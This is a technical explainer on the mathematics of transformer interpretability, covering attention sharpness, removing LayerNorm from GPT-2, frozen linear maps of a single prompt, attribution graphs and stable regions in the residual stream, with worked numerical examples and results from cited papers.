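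- *Counting on Thinking* (2026) examines the heads that carried most of the attention to the letters in a game. On a scale from 0 to 1, their entropy averaged 0.63 in early games and 0.61 in later ones. With 1,000 visible tokens, that would correspond to an even spread over about 70.

Entropy is an imperfect guide, because a head could put half its weight on one token and spread the rest over many others. Still, these figures are far from what the hard approximation requires.

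Some peaked heads attend mostly to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) presents attention maps for GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek models in which the first token generally dominates after the first or second layer. In these models, the first token can attend only to itself, so its value does not depend on the rest of the prompt. If a head puts nearly all its weight on that token, the hard approximation is accurate, but the head adds almost the same vector whatever text follows.

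A head whose scores were always equal would average all the values with fixed weights and so be exactly linear. This is the limiting case of very broad heads. It is also a case of saturated attention, which *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) defines as splitting the weight evenly among tied top scores. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) reports that most heads in small language models attended either to about one position or to nearly all of them, though a few heads in the better of its two architectures fell in between. The newer measurements suggest that in-between heads are now the norm.

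### Keeping fewer tokens, or coarser weights

The most direct evidence on whether a model could work with hard attention comes from changing its attention weights. In *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*, Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026) removed the smallest attention weights throughout Qwen2.5-1.5B without retraining it, and measured perplexity on 2,048-token passages.

| Share of tokens kept for each query | Increase in perplexity |
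|---|---|
| Half | 0.13% |
| A quarter | 0.83% |
| About 1% | 90% |

Most of the small weights can be dropped, but even keeping about 20 tokens per query was not enough at the end of a passage, and hard attention would keep only one. The relative sizes of the weights matter too. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues kept only the tokens with above-average scores in one layer at a time. Giving those tokens equal weights instead of softmax weights raised the loss in all 28 layers.

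Zhu and colleagues got much better results with an approximation that kept all the tokens. They divided each weight by the largest, rounded the result to the nearest power of two on a logarithmic scale, with 2⁻²⁰ as the minimum, and rescaled the weights to sum to 1. In the two-token example, this changes the larger weight from 0.62 to 0.67 at a gap of 0.5, and from 0.88 to 0.89 at a gap of 2. Perplexity rose by less than 1% in nine of ten models and by 1.5% in Llama 3.1 70B. With two levels per doubling instead of one, it rose by 0.09% to 0.49% in the five models they tested.

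Zhu and colleagues round the attention weights to make attention faster, which also restores linear regions. As long as no rounded weight changes, the head averages the values with fixed weights, so its output is linear in the token vectors. If the keys are fixed, the boundaries between regions are flat, because a rounded weight changes where its score falls a set amount below the top score. The output jumps at these boundaries.

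The code assigns each token one of 21 levels, so a query with 1,000 visible tokens has more than 10¹³⁰⁰ conceivable codes, although the geometry rules out most of them. The boundaries depend on the chosen precision, as they do in the straight-line approximations to GELU.

Perplexity measures only the model's outputs, and the rounded version has the wrong derivatives. Its attention weights are constant within each piece, whereas the true weight has a sensitivity of 0.235 at a gap of 0.5. The rounded model can therefore make nearly the same predictions as the original but poorly represent how a small change in the prompt shifts attention.

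## LayerNorm and RMSNorm: removing them from GPT-2

Normalization is the remaining nonlinear step in a transformer layer. It acts before every attention block and MLP, and once more before the output matrix turns the residual stream into logits, the scores for each possible next token. Researchers have removed it from trained GPT-2 models with only a small increase in loss.

Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek models use RMSNorm, according to *Transformers without Normalization* (2025). For a vector x with d entries, it computes

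RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r, where r = √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

Here r is the root mean square of the entries, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ holds one learned gain per entry. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies by the gains, and adds learned biases β.

### The Jacobian ignores changes in length

Set the gains to 1 and ignore ε. The gradient of r is x/(dr), so the product rule gives the Jacobian

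J = (1/r)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

The matrix in brackets removes the part of a change in the input that lies along x and keeps the rest. At the input (3, 1), r is √5 ≈ 2.24 and the output is (1.34, 0.45). The Jacobian has rows (0.045, −0.134) and (−0.134, 0.402), and multiplying it by (3, 1) gives (0, 0).

In the earlier bias-free examples of ReLU, ReGLU and ReLU attention, the Jacobian times the input was one, two and three times the output, respectively. For RMSNorm the multiple is zero, because multiplying the input by a positive constant doesn't change the output.

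The same fact implies that RMSNorm has no linear region in two or more dimensions. Suppose it were affine on some open set, with matrix A. Its Jacobian would equal A throughout the set, so Ax would be zero for every x in the set. A would then have to be the zero matrix, which would make the output constant on the set. But the output points in the same direction as the input, and any open set contains inputs that point in different directions.

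For LayerNorm, this argument requires at least three dimensions, because subtracting the mean removes one. With two entries and no ε, the normalized output is (1, −1) or (−1, 1) unless the entries are equal. With ε included, LayerNorm and RMSNorm are both analytic, so they have no linear regions, by the argument in the first section.

### When a fixed factor is a good approximation

RMSNorm would be linear if r were constant. How much r changes depends on the direction the input moves. The table shows the effect of moving the input by 10% of its length, with changes in the output given as a fraction of the output's length.

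| Direction of the push | Change in the input's length | True change in the output | Change predicted with r fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the input | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| At 45° | 7.3% | 6.6% | 10% |
| At right angles | 0.5% | 10.0% | 10% |

A push at right angles to a vector, with a tenth of its length, makes the vector only about 0.5% longer, since √(1 + 0.1²) is about 1.005. With the fixed factor, the output is therefore off by about 0.5% of its true length, which is a twentieth of the change being predicted.

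In many dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given vector. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 entries, so the cosine between a random direction and the input is typically about 0.036 in size. Adding a random vector 10% as long as the input changes the input's length by about 0.5%, give or take 0.4 percentage points. Treating the normalization factor as fixed is therefore often a good local approximation. It fails for large changes, and for any component whose learned output points along the stream's current direction.

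### Sign cells become cones

RMSNorm without gains keeps each input in the same cell if the MLP has no biases. A first-layer neuron's pre-activation is then w·x, and multiplying x by a positive number cannot change the sign of w·x. Each cell is therefore a cone, meaning it contains the whole ray from the origin through any of its points, and this RMSNorm only moves an input along its ray.

In the two-neuron example without the bias, the pre-activations are x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The inputs (3, 1), (6, 2) and (0.3, 0.1) all have code 11, and RMSNorm sends all three to (1.34, 0.45). Balestriero and colleagues draw this geometry as a circle that the MLP divides into regions.

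With ReLU, the MLP's output for a token in a given cell is Ax/r, where A is that cell's matrix. All the curvature inside the cell comes from 1/r, a single number per token. With GELU or SiLU, dividing by r doesn't change the sign code either, but the output also depends on the size of the normalized pre-activations.

The cones apply only within a single layer. After the MLP adds its output, the residual stream is x + Ax/r. Doubling x doubles only the first term, so the sum can change direction and a later neuron's sign can flip.

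### What gains, centering and biases change

Gains multiply each entry by a fixed number, so an engineer can build them into the next weight matrix. open-machine's *Llama-3.1-8B-FlashNorm* has this change throughout, and its developer describes it as mathematically equivalent to the original Llama 3.1 8B. The gains tilt the sides of the cells, which are still flat-sided cones. Subtracting the mean is also linear, so it can move into the next matrix too. Because of this subtraction, adding the same number to every entry doesn't change which cell an input is in.

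Biases have a larger effect because they are added after the division. Neuron 2 in the running example has pre-activation x₁ + x₂ − 2, so it is on at (3, 1). RMSNorm reduces x₁ + x₂ to 1.79, which turns the neuron off. The sum of two normalized entries can never exceed 2, so no input can turn this neuron on.

If the neuron's bias were −1, it would be on for every input within 60° of the direction (1, 1), whatever the input's length. The cells are therefore still cones when the code is computed after RMSNorm, but in three or more dimensions their walls are curved like the side of an ice-cream cone instead of flat.

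*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses this folding to study which components of a model feed into which others. Only the factor 1/σ still depends on the input. It scales everything a component reads at one position equally, so it does not change which earlier component has the strongest connection to that component, but it does change the strength of a path through several layers.

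### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced each token's standard deviation with one constant, the average over 16 sample prompts, which makes LayerNorm an affine map. Earlier work had found that the standard deviation varies little between inputs, except at the first token and end-of-text tokens, where it is much larger.

Freezing all 25 LayerNorms of GPT-2 small at once broke the model beyond repair, so Heimersheim removed them gradually during fine-tuning:

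1. Fine-tune with every LayerNorm active for about 200 steps.
2. Freeze the LayerNorms before the MLPs, one layer at a time.
3. Freeze those before attention, first for the queries and keys and then for the values, which were more sensitive.
4. Freeze the final LayerNorm.
5. Remove the separate constants that the first and end-of-text tokens had used until then.

A typical run took about 1,000 steps, 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The best model without LayerNorm reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a model fine-tuned for just as long with LayerNorm. On the Pile, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters with the same training compute.

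In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They recalculated the average standard deviation during training and froze it for each LayerNorm only when they removed that LayerNorm. They also added a penalty that pushed the standard deviations at different positions towards a common value. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText, and the control is again a model fine-tuned with LayerNorm for the same number of steps.

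| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | GPU hours | Control | Without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 157 million | 1.5 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 259 million | 3.5 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 310 million | 8 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 413 million | 26 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.025 in cross-entropy loss raises perplexity by about 2.6%. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the increase, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small but lasting benefit.

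The XL model's average loss on the Pile was 130, compared with 2.47 for the control, although its median loss was only slightly higher than the original model's. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high average to extreme overconfidence on a handful of sequences. When they filtered out texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the average fell to 2.40.

These experiments show that a GPT-2 model can learn to work without the division, but not that the original model's scaling factor was nearly constant. In GPT-2 Medium, one early layer raises the length of the first token's vector from about 500 to 3,600, too large a change for a single constant factor to handle. In the version without LayerNorm, this length stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, so fine-tuning changed the model to make a constant factor work. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their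 attention fell only from 55% to 45%, so attention sinks do not depend entirely on the first token's length.

### Effects on interpretability methods

Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component, such as an attention head, contributes to a token's logit. It multiplies the head's output by the final normalization factor from the original run and then by the output matrix. Removing the head's output from the final residual stream would also change that factor, so the estimate can be wrong. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimate with the actual effect of this removal in GPT-2 small and found an average error of 49% of the true effect. Without LayerNorm the error was zero, because the step from the residual stream to the logits is then affine.

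Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. This method uses a gradient to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one prompt into another. Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 prompts in which the model has to choose between names, at points where the method was known to work badly. The curvature that makes this linear estimate inaccurate must come mainly from attention and the MLPs, the only nonlinear parts left.

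Removing LayerNorm also disabled GPT-2's confidence neurons. These neurons, found in the last MLP, write in directions that hardly affect the ranking of the next tokens but lengthen the residual stream vector. The final LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits and makes the prediction less certain. Replacing the activity of any of the top three confidence neurons with its average raised the loss in GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

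That version was also overconfident, with the entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of confidence neurons explains all of this. Still, GPT-2 had learned to use the nonlinearity of its final LayerNorm to make its predictions less confident, and a model without that LayerNorm lacks this mechanism.

### Newer and larger models

GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, still appears to be the largest language model to have had all its normalization removed after training. In a 2025 post, Baroni, Khara and colleagues say they started work on the Pythia models but ran out of time. The 2026 conference version of their paper has a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Their April 2026 slides for the conference list larger models as an open question.

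In *DaMN*, Ryabykin, Zhelavskaya and colleagues (2026) replaced normalization with affine maps, mainly in image models. In GPT-2 they could safely delete about 70% of the normalization layers. They also applied their calibration procedure to Qwen2.5, a newer model family, but had to collect the statistics in double precision to limit numerical errors.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) describes a way to remove every LayerNorm at once. Each normalization layer outputs a weighted average of LayerNorm and a fixed affine map, and the weight on LayerNorm falls smoothly to zero during fine-tuning. Compared with the same controls, loss on OpenWebText rose by 0.056 in the small model, 0.033 in the medium model and 0.051 in XL, and was unchanged in the large model.

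The final normalization is the hardest to remove because it prevents training from lowering the loss by lengthening the last stream vector. Its Jacobian is zero along the input direction, so lengthening the vector doesn't change the logits. Without the normalization, a longer vector gives larger logits, which lowers the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest logit. Kanavalau and colleagues countered this with a penalty that held the vector's length near a fixed target. Their fully norm-free XL model had a loss of 2.65 on the Pile instead of 130, though their procedure differed in other ways too.

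The same researchers tested the method on a more modern design by training models that use SwiGLU and RMSNorm on children's stories. Removing all normalization during training raised the final loss by 0.8% to 1.8%. The largest model had only 30 million parameters.

### Training without normalization

Developers can also leave normalization out from the start. *Transformers without Normalization* replaces it with Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

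DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

The S-shaped function tanh acts on each entry separately, and α is a single learned number. DyT is almost linear near zero and flattens out for large entries. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) describes DyT as performing as well as normalization and proposes another function, Derf, which is a rescaled version of Φ, the cumulative normal distribution inside GELU. The 2026 conference version reports that Derf beat LayerNorm, RMSNorm and DyT in tests on images, speech and DNA.

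Neither substitute restores linear regions, because tanh and Φ are smooth and curved. DyT also loses the conic cells. A neuron with pre-activation x₁ − 2x₂ is on at both (3, 1) and (0.3, 0.1), with or without RMSNorm. After DyT with α = 1 and no gains or biases, it is still on at (0.3, 0.1) but off at (3, 1), because tanh shrinks the 3 by a larger factor than the 1.

DyT has a simpler Jacobian than LayerNorm because each output depends on only one input, so the matrix is zero off the diagonal. *SCALAR* (2025), an interpretability study of toy language models, uses DyT because computing the Jacobian of an MLP block with LayerNorm would have taken too much compute.

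*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) replaces LayerNorm with BandNorm, a piecewise affine function that limits the total size of the positive and negative entries separately. A GPT-2-sized model trained with BandNorm reached a loss of 3.318, compared with 3.134 with LayerNorm. Training with LayerNorm and removing it afterwards raised the loss much less.

### What remains nonlinear

GPT-2 without LayerNorm still has GELU and softmax attention, so it has no linear regions. Somani also replaced those two functions, using leaky ReLU in the MLPs and sparsemax in the attention. Like softmax, sparsemax turns scores into weights that sum to 1, but it is piecewise linear in the scores and can give a token exactly zero weight. This model had a loss of 3.197 with LayerNorm. Removing all 25 LayerNorms over 1.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning raised the loss by only 0.009.

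The resulting model is exactly piecewise polynomial. The pieces are still not affine, because attention multiplies queries by keys and uses the products to weight the values, so each attention layer can triple the degree, as with the ReLU attention described earlier.

However, the step from the final stream to the logits is affine. Somani used this to prove guarantees about a small part of the model that chooses between single and double closing quotation marks. The proof required replacing an attention head with a short program that selects tokens by fixed rules. For each of 1,280 prompts, the choice provably stays the same if no entry of the final stream vector changes by more than 0.015.

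## An exact linear map for a single prompt

Removing LayerNorm meant retraining GPT-2, and the result was still a curved function. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) leaves the model unchanged and looks for a linear map that reproduces its output on one prompt. Every prompt has such a map, exact up to rounding error. The title of the paper's first version misleadingly described language models as locally linear, since the map matches the model at the prompt itself but not at nearby inputs.

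### Freezing one run of the model

RMSNorm, SiLU and attention all multiply a vector by factors that depend on the input, so their outputs have the form A(x)x. Golden runs the model on a prompt and holds these factors fixed at the values they take, which makes the remaining computation linear.

| Component | Held fixed | Still varies with the input |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | The root mean square r | The vector divided by r |
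| Ungated SiLU or GELU | σ(z) or Φ(z) | The pre-activation z |
| SwiGLU | The gate branch, SiLU(Wx) | The linear branch, Vx |
| Attention | The attention weights | The values |

Each component still gives the same output on this prompt, because the fixed factors are the ones the model actually used. Matrix multiplications and residual additions are already linear. For a prompt whose tokens have the embeddings x₀ to x_k, the whole model therefore reduces to

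y = A₀x₀ + A₁x₁ + … + A_k x_k

where y is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. Golden calls the matrices the detached Jacobian, because ordinary differentiation software computes them once it treats the fixed factors as constants. Vectors in Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 entries, so an eight-token prompt gives eight matrices with about 75 million entries in total. Computing them took about ten seconds on one GPU.

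The method requires a model without biases in its linear layers, as in many open-weight models. A bias in an MLP or a value projection would add a constant and make the map affine. Biases on queries and keys would leave the map linear, because they affect only the attention weights, which the method holds fixed.

Golden tested Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and also gave examples from Phi 4, OLMo 2, a Ministral model and a distilled DeepSeek model. The linear map's error, as a fraction of the output vector's length, was near 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and below 10⁻¹³ in double precision, a drop expected of rounding error. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the embeddings gave a result far from the true output.

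### What the matrices contain

A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into terms, each responding to one input direction and producing one output direction. The singular value gives a term's strength. Golden uses the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, to measure how many terms matter. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the first token's matrix averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. At 1.01, the strongest term accounts for 99% of the sum of squares.

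Golden also translated the directions into words by finding the tokens that match them best. Llama 3.2 3B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". The strongest output directions decoded to words such as "most" and "first". The input directions decoded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated tokens. In Qwen 3 14B, maps that stopped at early layers were unintelligible, but by layer 25 they decoded to words about bridges and exits. The predicted word, "only", was prominent in later layers.

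Some of this follows from the construction, because the contributions of all the terms must add up to the vector that the model decodes as "most". When a few terms dominate, their output directions will therefore tend to decode to the same word. The weaker terms are more informative. In Qwen 3 4B, some of them decoded to related words in other languages for 38 of the 100 phrases, such as the Chinese for "vase" and "window" after "The broken", but this rarely happened in Llama.

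In a pilot experiment, Golden computed the map for "The Golden Gate" up to an intermediate layer, applied it to the embeddings of a different prompt, "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued the prompt with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as evidence that the map captures meaning. But a matrix dominated by one term sends almost every input to a multiple of the same vector, so the method may amount to adding a fixed vector, which researchers already do to steer models. Comparing the two methods would show whether the matrix has any advantage.

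### The right value and the wrong slope

For SiLU, the fixed factor is σ(x), the averaged slope from the earlier section on soft regions, and the Jacobian is the derivative. At x = 1, the factor is 0.731 and the derivative is 0.928. Multiplying the input by the factor gives the true output, while multiplying it by the derivative gives a value 27% too high.

The Jacobian is meant for predicting changes. Starting from the known output at x = 1 and adding the derivative times the step gives the tangent line, which can be compared with the frozen map at other inputs:

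| Input x | SiLU(x) | Frozen map, 0.731x | Tangent line, 0.731 + 0.928(x − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.197 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |

At x = 1.1, the frozen map is off by 0.021 and the tangent line by 0.0015. Halving the step roughly halves the frozen map's error but cuts the tangent line's error to about a quarter. The frozen map underestimates the change by about a fifth, however small the step.

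The frozen map is better for one large change, setting a neuron's pre-activation x to zero. The factor σ(x) is the slope of the line from the origin to the point on SiLU's curve at x, so it gives the exact effect of that change.

Golden describes the models as "pointwise" linear rather than piecewise linear, and expects the matrices to differ greatly even a short distance away because the function is so curved. Golden argues that this matters less for language models, since real prompts use a fixed set of token embeddings and never the points between them. That is true of the input, but it also means that the map for one prompt does not predict the effect of changing a single word. The vectors inside the model, however, can vary continuously, and many interpretability experiments deliberately shift them.

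*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) describes a map for that second purpose. Within a given context, a linear model with 32 dimensions estimates how GPT-2 Large's final output shifts when researchers add a vector at each layer, whereas Golden's map reproduces the output. The model's predicted sensitivity for each layer matched GPT-2 Large's almost perfectly on tasks such as detecting toxicity and irony. With the number of dimensions fixed, the match was closer for larger language models.

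### Euler's relation

An old result by Leonhard Euler explains when the Jacobian times the input gives the output. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying its input by any positive number c multiplies its output by cᵏ:

f(cx) = cᵏ f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to c gives J(cx)x = kcᵏ⁻¹f(x). Setting c to 1 leaves

J(x)x = k f(x)

The multiples found in earlier sections are the functions' degrees of homogeneity: zero for RMSNorm, one for ReLU layers, two for ReLU-gated blocks and three for ReLU attention.

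A ReLU network without biases has degree one at any depth, and its frozen map is the Jacobian of the current cell. Golden adapted the method from earlier work on bias-free ReLU networks that remove noise from images.

In a ReLU-gated block without biases, the two matrices differ. For example, if a neuron has gate weights (1, −1) and linear weights (1, 1), then at the input (3, 1) the gate branch gives 2 and the linear branch gives 4, so the output is 8.

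- Freezing the gate at 2 gives the map (2, 2), and 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8.
- The Jacobian also includes the gate's own response, 4 × (1, −1). The total is (6, −2), and 6 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 16.

SwiGLU is not homogeneous of any degree, because SiLU's shape depends on the scale of its input. For a SwiGLU neuron with one input and both weights equal to 1, the Jacobian times the input is 2.27 times the output at x = 1 and 2.14 times the output at x = 3. A transformer combines SwiGLU with functions that are homogeneous of different degrees, so its Jacobian times its input has no fixed relation to its output.

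### Many maps give the same output

In the ReLU-gated example, freezing the linear branch instead of the gate gives the map (4, −4), which is the gate's part of the Jacobian. Multiplying it by (3, 1) also gives 8. Both maps are exact at this input, but they attribute the output to the two input coordinates differently.

The difference is clearest when the branches depend on separate inputs. Suppose a SwiGLU neuron's gate depends only on x₁ and its linear branch only on x₂, so its output is SiLU(x₁)x₂. At (x₁, x₂) = (2, 3), the output is 5.285.

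| Frozen part | Linear map | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate branch, SiLU(x₁) = 1.762 | (0, 1.762) | 0 | 5.285 |
| σ(x₁) = 0.881 and linear branch, x₂ = 3 | (2.642, 0) | 5.285 | 0 |
| Average of the two maps | (1.321, 0.881) | 2.642 | 2.642 |

Golden's method corresponds to the first row. For Gerstner and Schütze's neuron that adjusts the evidence for the word "review" when a verb is likely, the method would attribute the output entirely to that evidence, although the output also depends on the verb detector.

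Any weighted average of the first two maps is also exact. Reproducing one output is a very weak requirement, because for any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² sends x to y. An error of 10⁻¹³ therefore confirms that the software works, but it is not evidence that the map explains the model. The frozen map is more informative than this matrix because it comes from the model's own weights, but showing that it is useful requires a different kind of test.

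Researchers use different conventions. *RelP* (2025) describes a method for finding the components responsible for a behaviour, and for gated models it uses the "half rule", which halves the gradient through a product and so gives the average in the last row of the table. It has no special rule for attention, so the attention weights can change. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) also uses the half rule but freezes the attention weights. Halving makes the contributions add up to the output instead of twice the output, but any other weighted average of the two maps would also make them add up to the output.

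### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) avoid having to choose a branch by replacing the MLPs with a trained substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. It has millions of units, called features, which are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature outputs its pre-activation if that exceeds a learned threshold, and zero otherwise.

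They trained substitutes for an 18-layer test model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. They then ran the test model with the substitute in place of its MLPs, on prompts where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. The most likely next token matched the original's on half of these prompts.

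To study one prompt more closely, Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention weights and normalization factors at their original values and add a constant vector wherever the substitute's output differs from the MLP's. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but the construction guarantees this, as it does for Golden's map.

An attribution graph shows how the features in this model influence one another. An edge's strength is the first feature's activation multiplied by the total weight of all linear paths to the second. The incoming edges, constant terms included, add up to the second feature's pre-activation. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already described a strictly linear graph of this kind, using transcoders that each replace a single MLP.

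These changes restore a form of linear regions. With attention and normalization frozen, the thresholds are the only nonlinear parts left, so each of the finitely many combinations of active features determines one affine map. That map holds until some feature crosses its threshold, whereas Golden's map is exact only at the prompt. But the regions belong to the substitute, and they differ between prompts because the frozen values and constants do.

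Later papers apply the method to open-weight models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses it on Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with a separate transcoder for each layer. Tracing a graph takes a few seconds to a minute or two. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to Gemma 3 4B with images. Human experts work out the final circuit from the graph.

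### Testing the graphs by intervention

Since the match on the original prompt is guaranteed, Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the original model. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, and suppressing those for the final 9 changed it to 91. In both cases only the ones digit changed, as the graph suggested.

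They also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly.

A stricter test is to make the same change in the original model and the frozen one, then compare the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed much more after further layers, especially in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization factors cause this. The original model rescales the vector after a change, while the frozen model keeps dividing by the original factor.

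The substitute may also reach the right output through different steps from the model's. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post, argues that the penalty for active features encourages this. If a model solves a task in two steps, a transcoder can reproduce the output perfectly without computing the intermediate result. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. In one prompt, per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder did not.

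*DifFRACT* (2026) reports similar tests on FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that generates images. The effects of removing single features from the original model matched the graphs about as well as in Anthropic's language-model tests. The researchers traced the causes of 86 features, which they took from their case studies rather than choosing at random.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits through the model's own neurons, so they need no substitute and avoid its errors. They freeze SiLU's factor σ(z), the attention weights and the normalization factors, and apply the half rule to gated products. They then test the selected neurons in the unfrozen model.

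Their main test uses sentence openings such as "The parents", which Llama 3.1 8B should continue with "are", not "is". They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the rest to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons was enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed nearly all of it.

The frozen gradients identified important neurons better than integrated gradients, a method that averages the model's true gradients at several points between two inputs. Although the frozen map has the wrong slope, the test replaces whole activations instead of shifting them slightly, and the SiLU example showed that the frozen factor can predict the effect of a large change better than the true slope does.

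Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and sorted 23 of them by hand into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Scaling the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. They chose the scaling factor separately for each group, which made it easier to change the answer. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

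### What frozen attention leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues kept attention weights fixed during their feature interventions, so those tests could not detect effects that work by changing attention. One example they give of where this matters is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it, which was probably because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B from the correct option but not how the model identified that option as correct.

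*A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) gives an exact formula for the missing part. An attention head's Jacobian is the frozen map plus a term for the changing weights. For changes to the query token's vector, that term depends on the covariance of the attended tokens, with each token counted in proportion to its attention weight:

C = p₁(x₁ − μ)(x₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + p_n(x_n − μ)(x_n − μ)ᵀ

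where μ is their weighted average.

In the earlier two-token head at a = 3 and b = 1, the weighted variance of the tokens is 0.420, and the output's slope in b has three parts:

| Role of b | Contribution to the slope |
|---|---|
| Value, with attention weights frozen | 0.119 |
| Query | 0.420 |
| Key | −0.210 |
| Total | 0.329 |

The covariance is zero if one token has all the weight or if the attended tokens are identical. The frozen map is therefore most likely to mislead for heads that spread their attention over different tokens. The entropy measurements described earlier suggest that such heads are common.

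Newer tools are designed to explain the attention weights as well. Neuronpedia offers a circuit tracer for Qwen3-1.7B that replaces the attention heads with sparse units and the MLPs with transcoders. For each sparse unit, the tracer lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to attention between two positions. The resulting graph could show that "Aunt" led the model to "Sally", but the explanation would depend on a trained substitute for the attention heads as well as one for the MLPs.

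## Stable regions in Qwen2 and OLMo

Sign codes and frozen maps start from a network's internal parts, but researchers can also look for regions by moving the residual stream a little at a time and measuring how the output changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues did this with Qwen2 and OLMo models in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024). In areas they called stable regions, the output hardly changed, but it changed abruptly at the narrow borders of these regions.

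### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

The idea came from an experiment on GPT-2 small in Heimersheim and Mendel's *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2* (2024). They rotated the stream vector after the first layer, at the last of ten tokens, in random directions while keeping its length fixed. When the vector came from real text, the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. They call this flat area around a real vector an activation plateau. Vectors drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau.

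Heimersheim and Mendel were looking for signs of error correction. Many researchers think that models represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features would then interfere slightly with one another, and a network that computes with them would have to suppress the noise. Plateaus fit this theory, but one reader replied that they could arise without superposition. Heimersheim and Mendel also warned of simpler explanations, since a random vector is unlike anything GPT-2 normally processes.

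In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built more realistic artificial vectors from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into a few active parts. These vectors did not have plateaus like those around real activations either.

### Moving from one prompt to another

Janiak and colleagues replaced the random directions with paths between prompts. Let A and B be the stream vectors after the first layer, at the last token, for two different prompts. They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced A with

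A + α(B − A)

for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. For each value, they measured d(α), the distance between the new final stream vector and the original one. Dividing by d(1) gives a curve that starts at 0 and ends at 1. The earlier tokens always come from the first prompt, so at α = 1 the model combines the second prompt's last vector with the first prompt's context.

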